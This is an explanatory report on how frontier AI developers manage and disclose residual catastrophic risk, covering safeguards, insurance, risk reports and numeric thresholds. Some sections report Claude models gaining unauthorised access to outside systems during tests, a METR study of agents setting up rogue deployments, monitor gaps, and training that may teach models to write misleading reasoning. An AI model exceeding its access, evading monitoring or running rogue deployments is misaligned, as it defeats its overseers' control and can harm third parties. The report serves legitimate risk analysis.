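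A halt avoids the risk from the stronger models the company would otherwise have built, for as long as it lasts. It does much less about the risk from the model that triggered the halt, because that model's weights still exist and someone may try to steal them. Only security safeguards reduce the risk of theft.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a broader promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which had required it to delay a model if the safeguards weren't ready. It did so because of what it calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

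A pause removes the risk that a company itself contributes, but total risk falls by less if attackers can switch to a rival's equally capable model. A company with such rivals therefore has good reason to doubt the value of pausing alone. The case for doubt is much weaker for a company well ahead of the others, because attackers would have no equally capable model to switch to.

Anthropic accepts that point in Appendix A of its policy, where it still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

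- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead first.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

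If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

These promises are narrow. In the policy, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would not trigger either promise. The promises also apply only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals' future models or about all their safeguards, and companies guard both kinds of information closely. Anthropic has not promised to delay in what is probably the most likely situation, where several companies have similarly advanced models and at least one is careless or secretive. It added in April 2026 that it may pause in other cases too, and the current text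 says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but this does not commit it to pause.

### Withholding a model or limiting its users

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, from the general public. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* dates the model's "strictly limited distribution" from early April. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, and only a handful of organisations could use it.

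Withholding a model avoids nearly all the risk of misuse by people without access, because they can't try to jailbreak it. The model could still be stolen, or misused by the few who do have access. Withholding also tends to be temporary. On 9 June, less than three months after limiting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. Withholding had given Anthropic time to build safeguards, which it then relied on to reduce a risk it had previously avoided.

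Anthropic used the same arrangement in November for the models announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two versions share weights but have different safeguards. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, while organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, when those safeguards flag a request, most Claude applications automatically send cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and biology questions to Claude Opus 5. The bank in the earlier example did something similar when it sent mortgage questions to its staff. The user may still get an answer, but without the newest model's extra ability, which is considerable. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The newer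 Opus 5.5 might be too strong to be the fallback, since it scored 67.6% on the same test without its safeguards.

The split release reduces the risk of misuse by the general public but does not avoid it. If the safeguards catch an unapproved user's request, Fable 5.2 adds no risk beyond the older model's, but a user who finds a working jailbreak gets the same model as approved organisations. Safeguards are looser for those organisations, so Anthropic relies on its vetting, which would not stop a dishonest employee or a hacker with a stolen login. The split release also does not protect against theft of the weights.

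The group of approved users has also grown, from a handful of organisations in April to open applications in November. Each expansion gives defenders a better tool for finding and fixing flaws, but avoids a little less of the risk. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes caught harmless requests from other users, though on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. It later reworked the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

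### Removing a dangerous ability

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot choose its users or make them run a classifier, so it has to change the model itself before publication. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

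It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two other models on the same test:

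| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without them it would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the gain and released the rest. Even the predecessor was strong for an open model. In NIST's tests, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. Moonshot therefore reduced the risk modestly and avoided very little of it. Removing obvious hacking lessons from training does not remove the skill, because an AI that understands code well enough to repair it can often find ways to break it.

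Moonshot had set itself the narrower goal of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The cuts mattered more by that measure, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and become the better free tool for attackers, while the released version scored below DeepSeek's. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. But an attacker can retrain open weights on the material Moonshot removed, and Moonshot would have no way of noticing.

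### Withdrawing a model after release

NIST covers withdrawal in MANAGE 2.4, where it asks organisations to have the means to replace, disconnect or switch off an AI system whose behaviour or results do not fit its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so.

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them, because the US government ordered it on 12 June 2026 to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5.

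Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Schenck (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

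For nearly three weeks, the shutdown avoided almost all risk of customers misusing the two models, but it could not undo anything people had done with them in the first three days. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the shutdown avoided little of the danger that prompted it, because anyone looking for those flaws could use another model. Still, the episode showed that a developer that runs its model on its own servers, or on those of a few cloud partners, can cut everyone off quickly. Moonshot could close its own service for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but any copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

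### Moving the cost to someone else

Developers transfer risk through contracts. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, determines which losses a company might need to transfer. An insurer agrees to pay certain losses, up to a limit, in return for a premium. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses, such as the chatbot supplier's promise to reimburse the bank. A developer can give its customers an indemnity, or ask them for one in case their use of the model harms somebody. Usage terms forbid certain uses and can make a customer who breaks them responsible for the result. A contract between a developer and its customer does not bind outsiders, so the victims of a cyberattack may still be able to sue the developer.

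Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions insurance or indemnities in its frontier safety framework. Both use contracts to control risk instead. OpenAI's safeguards include banning users who violate its usage policies, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Leaving out insurance and indemnities is reasonable in documents about preventing catastrophes. Insurance can be useful for ordinary losses, such as a customer's claim over faulty code, but the frameworks don't cover those.

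The usual argument is that nobody can really take over the risk of a catastrophe, because the losses would exceed what any insurer or company could pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and $1 billion in insurance, and its model enables a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage, which is near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe economic harm. Even if a court holds the developer liable for all of the damage, the victims can collect at most $51 billion and must bear the other $149 billion themselves.

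The shortfall also gives the developer less reason to be careful. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer and its insurer can expect to pay only 1% of $51 billion, or $510 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would prevent twice its cost in expected damage, but the developer would spend more on it than it and its insurer would save. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Stricter liability laws could increase those damages without increasing the company's ability to pay them.

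Such a risk is hard to insure. Insurers can afford to cover house fires because few houses burn at once, whereas one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers also set premiums from records of past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Where the harm is mass death, insurance can compensate families, but people still bear the risk of dying.

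Governments have backed insurance before when private insurers withdrew cover, and they could do so for AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, American insurers must offer that cover, and the Treasury shares their losses above a certain point, within an overall limit of $100 billion a year. A similar backstop for AI would make more money available to victims. However, it would transfer the risk to taxpayers, many of whom could be victims, and a developer that got the backstop for free would have even less reason to pay for safeguards.

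Compulsory insurance could preserve more of that incentive. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear power stations to buy private insurance, and to contribute if an accident at any station costs more than its insurance covers. This provides about $16 billion and gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, though $16 billion would cover only 8% of the losses in the example above. Each would also have to contribute much more, because there are far fewer developers than reactors.

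An insurer with its own money at stake might also inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones. To do this, it would need access to the test results and some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the developer could not legally release the model, so a rule meant to transfer the risk would force the developer to avoid it.

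## What do developers write down about the residual risk?

Customers, insurers and the public rely mostly on what developers choose to publish about the risk that remains in frontier models. Anthropic publishes the most. Every few months it issues a Risk Report that rates the catastrophic risk its models pose after mitigation. OpenAI requires its staff to assess residual risk before releasing a High model, but does not promise to publish the assessment. Google DeepMind also assesses residual risk, but its framework is built around capability levels, which describe a model before anyone adds safeguards.

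### What Anthropic must put in a Risk Report

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe each threat, present its evidence about the models, and discuss how well its safeguards work. It must also state how much risk remains from each threat after mitigation, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it.

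Anthropic calls the risk that remains "remaining absolute risk", which is closer to the ISO definition of residual risk than to the wording of MANAGE 1.4. Because the risk is "absolute", Anthropic can't subtract the help attackers could get from a rival's model. It has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the marginal risk, the amount its models add to the existing danger, is small.

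Anthropic's overall risk assessment is narrower than NIST's "sum of all unmitigated risks". It covers only a few kinds of catastrophe and excludes cyberattacks by the company's users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this exclusion odd, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to count. Anthropic rates its overall risk as low, but that rating leaves out the kind of misuse that led the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

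Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from its previous description. A register entry like the bank's needs the same kind of update, because a residual-risk figure is accurate only while the mitigation behind it works.

### How the ratings changed during 2026

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. Its second *Risk Report* (2026) followed on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The policy requires a third by mid-February 2027. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the table below, the August wording for weapons is Mowshowitz's summary, which covers known and new weapons together.

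| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

All of these ratings are in words. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has strictly defined where "very low" ends and "low" begins, and he is inclined to call the August misalignment risk "medium". Without a definition, the words he and Anthropic choose don't reliably show whether they agree about the danger.

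The February ratings also have little to do with how much Anthropic had done about each threat. For new weapons, Anthropic listed only one mitigation, which was to keep monitoring what its models could do. It rated the risk as low because it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team make such a weapon. In NIST's terms, Anthropic had largely accepted this risk without treating it, so the residual risk was nearly the same as the initial risk. For known weapons, by contrast, the rating depended on a set of working safeguards.

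In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued development passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do various beneficial things. It reached the same conclusion in August. NIST describes this kind of go/no-go weighing under MANAGE 1.1, but both times Anthropic weighed benefits that depend on its survival as a leading developer.

### Misaligned models

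In August, Anthropic set out its case on misalignment more formally than before. It divided the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). The contribution of each part is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

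and the total risk is the sum of the three. The last factor is where safeguards enter, so the formula describes residual risk in the ISO sense.

Anthropic rates the factors in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and it rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It thinks its safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. Mowshowitz disputes even "somewhat likely", arguing that a company that had failed to notice misalignment throughout its model would probably not have mitigated it either.

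The evidence comes largely from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned ones, and tests of the models' behaviour and ability to act covertly. Anthropic argues that its models are poor at planning anything complicated without writing it down in their chain of thought, where monitors can read it. It concedes that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail. It also acknowledges that dangerous traits might appear suddenly in larger models, that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

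The monitoring has known gaps. Automated monitors scan much of Anthropic's internal use, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. A filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two kinds of test it also discarded most of the real problems. Anthropic also found that its training process had taken the chain of thought into account when scoring the model in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview.

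Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

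Anthropic disclosed three of these cases on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth because it did not cover a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that case in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a research organisation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. Anthropic had therefore rated that model's misalignment risk without knowing about one of the most relevant things it had done.

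The wording of these risk judgments has changed slowly even though the models have improved quickly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns an early trial of this kind of report, in which Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic used the same words for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up mitigation work to keep risks low. The August report was the first to use a higher rating.

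Mowshowitz also finds an inconsistency in Anthropic's rating of the total risk. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as an attacker poisoning the training data, as "low". The total then can't be "very low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic can answer that it leaves engineered misalignment out of the main calculation and considers it separately, so "very low" could still be right for misalignment that arises by accident. But the total risk from misaligned models includes the engineered part, so by Anthropic's own ratings it is at least "low".

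### Automated research and development

In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks well but was far from fully automating research and development. It rated the risk very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it.

METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". It had argued mainly that full automation was far off, overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before then. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because evidence from after the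 release, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, supported the rating.

An organisation can evidently estimate a residual risk correctly and still document it badly. This might not matter much in a bank's risk register, because the bank can check next month how many customers lost money. Nobody can check a catastrophe rating against outcomes like this, so the quality of the written argument matters more.

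By August the evidence was harder to interpret. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, and the company said this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers once solved, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. But several of the company's most concrete tests no longer showed improvements, so it was less confident than in earlier reports. It had even less evidence about other fields, such as robotics, where it had one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped up research by 10%.

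Anthropic rated the risk as low and judged that no model had crossed its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

These two positions are compatible because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. In its example of doubled speed, a year of progress brings an 81-fold gain. Anthropic most fears self-accelerating research that produces a gain of at least 1,000-fold, and possibly 10 billion-fold, in a single year. A model could cross the threshold and still be far from producing gains that large.

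The disagreement still matters because crossing this threshold activates Anthropic's narrow promises to delay development and can make an outside review of the Risk Report compulsory. If METR's suspicion is correct, Anthropic's rating of the residual risk would still hold, but some obligations the company considered inactive in August might already have applied.

### Chemical and biological weapons

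The February rating for known weapons relied on the ASL-3 protections, including the classifiers. Two months later, Anthropic discovered that the classifiers had not been running for a large group of people.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's August disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated or tested Claude through its human-feedback platforms could use models without the biological classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them not very thoroughly. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations would have seen a problem. The group had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

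Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything these people had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but that it probably had similar problems it didn't know about.

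Anthropic therefore changed the February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", six months late. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, and few companies would have published it. It also shows a weakness in how developers support such ratings. Bounty hunters could not have found this gap by attacking the public product, because its classifiers were switched on. An auditor who used a simple list of controls and checked that each one operated everywhere the model was in use might have found it in a day.

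In a second incident, also in April, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the gap the day it learned of it.

Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons "low" in both February and August, but the comparison between the reports is less reassuring than the matching ratings suggest. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet give well-resourced teams any real help. In August, it said that its models might help relevant attackers significantly. In between, it had narrowed the threshold from models that can "significantly help" such attackers to models that can replace scarce experts. The rating used to depend on the model's weakness and now depends on stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may justify the unchanged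 rating, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, with very strict classifiers for biology.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as a high estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with a new weapon. He thinks this is too low, partly because it takes too little account of accidental releases. Anthropic gives the figure when describing the threat, before discussing its models and safeguards, so the figure is not an estimate of residual risk.

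### What Anthropic leaves out, and why

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report for reasons such as obeying the law or protecting its intellectual property, the public or someone's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. In the report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted some passages because they would make misuse easier and others because they would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. At least 200 employees see the final, unredacted text of each Risk Report.

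Safety is a sound reason to withhold some details. Instructions for disabling a monitor would help anyone who wanted to do so, and future models might learn them from their training data. However, Anthropic has shown that it can often disclose a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. In August it admitted that there were simple ways to turn off its internal monitoring, and it published the share of internal traffic that its monitors sample.

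Anthropic redacted one incident completely. Before publication, it had given an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review described the section as candid and largely faithful. But it rated the redacted incident among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. It also described one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

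This review is useful evidence, though it is unusual because a company's product was assessing the company's account of its products. It took 24 minutes. An abstract description of the incident would have met the safety and commercial reasons for redaction in most cases, so removing the whole incident looks hard to justify unless a law or contract required it.

The commercial reason for redaction is harder to test. Anthropic decides whether the public benefit of disclosing a secret outweighs the loss, which Anthropic itself would bear. Outsiders can't check that judgment without seeing the redacted text. For instance, the contents page of the February report lists an appendix with its title redacted, so readers can't tell from the listing whether the appendix matters.

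METR has seen such text under varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, which Anthropic had written for its own staff, and not on the records behind it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or prevented its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions, but readers had to take METR's word for that. For the November review, Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information.

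Those terms are better for readers, who at least learn when a company has hidden something important. But Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

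### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Before OpenAI releases a High model, its staff must compile a Safeguards Report. Under its framework, this internal document has to contain:

- the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, with the safeguards against each one
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk of severe harm
- any notable limitations of the information.

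As documentation, this fits MANAGE 1.4 well. It links each route to harm with its treatment, and the last item lets staff record what they could not test. It also covers one deployment at a time, which suits a company whose safeguards differ between customers.

Outsiders get less information, and the list of what OpenAI promises to publish does not include the residual-risk assessment. For major releases, the list covers the scope of its tests, the results for each field, its reasons for releasing the model and, if the model is rated High, information about the safeguards. OpenAI usually publishes this in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. It may summarise or redact the results and safeguards to protect its intellectual property or for safety.

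OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. No earlier OpenAI model had been treated this way. Readers could infer which standard of safeguards applied, and that OpenAI thought the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, since its rules would otherwise have forbidden the release. But "High" is a rating of what the model can do before safeguards are applied. A reader who took it as the remaining risk would overestimate that risk, though it would also be wrong to assume that the safeguards had removed the risk entirely.

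Google DeepMind's ratings have the same limitation. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical capability levels (CCLs) in machine-learning research as "CCL not reached". This result does not show that the remaining risk is negligible, because a model below those levels can still pose the lesser risks that Google DeepMind tracks.

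Meta promises to publish evidence for its residual-risk ratings, which is closer to what Anthropic does. The table below compares what the four companies write down, based on their policies and the documents described above.

| Developer and document | Is residual risk stated? | In what form? | Per threat or overall? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Yes | Words such as "low" | Both | Public, with redactions |
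| OpenAI, Safeguards Report | Yes | The framework does not specify | Per deployment, with routes to harm listed | Internal |
| OpenAI, system card | The framework does not require it | Capability rating and description of safeguards | Per field | Public |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon model card | The research result states capability only | "CCL not reached" | Per capability level | Public |
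| Meta, published reports | Promised | Rating after mitigation | Per catastrophic outcome | Public |

A software company that builds a product on an OpenAI model is a "downstream acquirer" under NIST's MANAGE 1.4, but OpenAI does not commit to showing such companies its assessment of the residual risk. Anthropic does more than NIST asks, because the public can read its reports as easily as customers can. It is unclear whether many people will, since the August report is 186 pages long and the warnings a small customer would need are scattered through it.

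### An assessment across four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a view of the remaining risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that does not depend on each company's own report. All four companies gave METR access to non-public information about the AI agents they use internally, and METR had more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. It examined whether these agents could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without the company's knowledge or permission.

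METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust, so a company that tried to shut one down would probably have succeeded. This is consistent with Anthropic's February rating of "very low but not negligible" for sabotage, because a small deployment that staff can stop is still far from a catastrophe. METR's conclusion is more informative than the rating because it specifies what could happen and what obstacle limits the damage. METR expected that obstacle to weaken substantially within months.

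## Can the residual risk be given a number?

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models "low" and Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", and readers can't tell how far apart these ratings are without numbers. In principle, residual risk is easy to calculate from probabilities and consequences, but several of these inputs are guesses, and errors in them multiply.

### How an estimate is built

An estimate starts from a threat scenario, a specific account of who attacks whom and how the model helps. "A small group with little training uses a public model to make a known pathogen" is more useful than "terrorists use AI" because analysts can ask how many such groups exist and where they usually fail. For a full assessment, analysts need to estimate many scenarios and add up the results.

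For each scenario they estimate five quantities. The values in this table are invented.

| Input | Value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 50 | Police and intelligence records |
| Share in which the model's help is decisive | 0.1 | Capability tests; trials with and without the model |
| Share of those that get past the safeguards | 0.05 | Red-teaming, jailbreak bounties, monitoring records |
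| Share of those that end in severe harm | 0.02 | Past attacks, expert judgment |
| Deaths per event | 2,000 | Past attacks, simulations of outbreaks |

The expected number of events is 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. At 2,000 deaths per event, that is 10 expected deaths a year. Without safeguards, every attacker would get the help, so the 0.05 would become 1, giving 0.1 events and 200 expected deaths a year. These are long-run averages. Almost every year would have no deaths, and a rare year would have about 2,000.

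If the true values of the first four inputs are all three times higher than the values used, the result is too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The true rate is then about 0.4 events a year, or one every two and a half years. If they are all three times lower, the true rate is one event in about 16,000 years.

Errors in the inputs are rarely all in the same direction. If they are independent, they partly cancel, so when each input could plausibly be off by a factor of three either way, the result could be off by a factor of about nine. But the errors may not be independent, because an analyst who underestimates the number of attackers may also underestimate their skill.

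Safeguard tests help estimate only the 0.05, and even that takes a lot of testing. If a developer hires expert attackers who work separately, 59 of them must all fail before it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar attackers would succeed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would succeed, it needs 299 failures and no successes. Real attackers may also have more time than the testers, or find a working jailbreak online.

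Capability tests help estimate the 0.1, but no test of a model can measure how many people want to misuse it. A developer can therefore know fairly well how much its safeguards help without knowing how much risk remains. In the example, the safeguards cut the risk by a factor of 20 whether there are 5 serious attempts a year or 500.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries have worked with numbers like these for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

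The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Aircraft makers cannot test a new design for a billion hours before anyone flies in it. Like nuclear engineers, they use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of smaller failures. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The failure probabilities for pumps, valves and other parts can come from tests and years of operating records.

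Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion. That figure is far too low if one event can disable all three, as debris from a failed engine did on a DC-10 over Iowa in 1989. A single jailbreak may likewise defeat both an AI model's refusals and the classifier behind them.

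Even regulators with good data disagree about how much risk is too much. Under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable at a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, the threshold is 1 in a billion. The invented AI example, at 1 in 200 for an event with 2,000 deaths, would exceed both limits, the British one by a factor of 50. This comparison is rough because people all over the world can use the same AI model, while a tunnel is in one place.

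It also matters whether a limit covers one hazard or all of them together. The American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total. An AI developer that set a separate limit for each threat would likewise have to make each one stricter than a limit on the total.

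### Proposals for limits on AI risk

Frontier developers mostly set limits on capabilities rather than on risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker) identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. For example, OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity may represent very different amounts of risk.

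Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. If different dangers are measured in the same units, the company can spend its safety budget where the money reduces risk most. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to see an estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable.

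In other industries, companies usually compare the estimated risk with a risk threshold and add safeguards if the estimate is higher. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that developers first choose a risk threshold and then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. From this, developers can work out how capable a system could be before the risk exceeded that threshold, and use that level as the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on capability tests, but the capability thresholds would have a stated justification.

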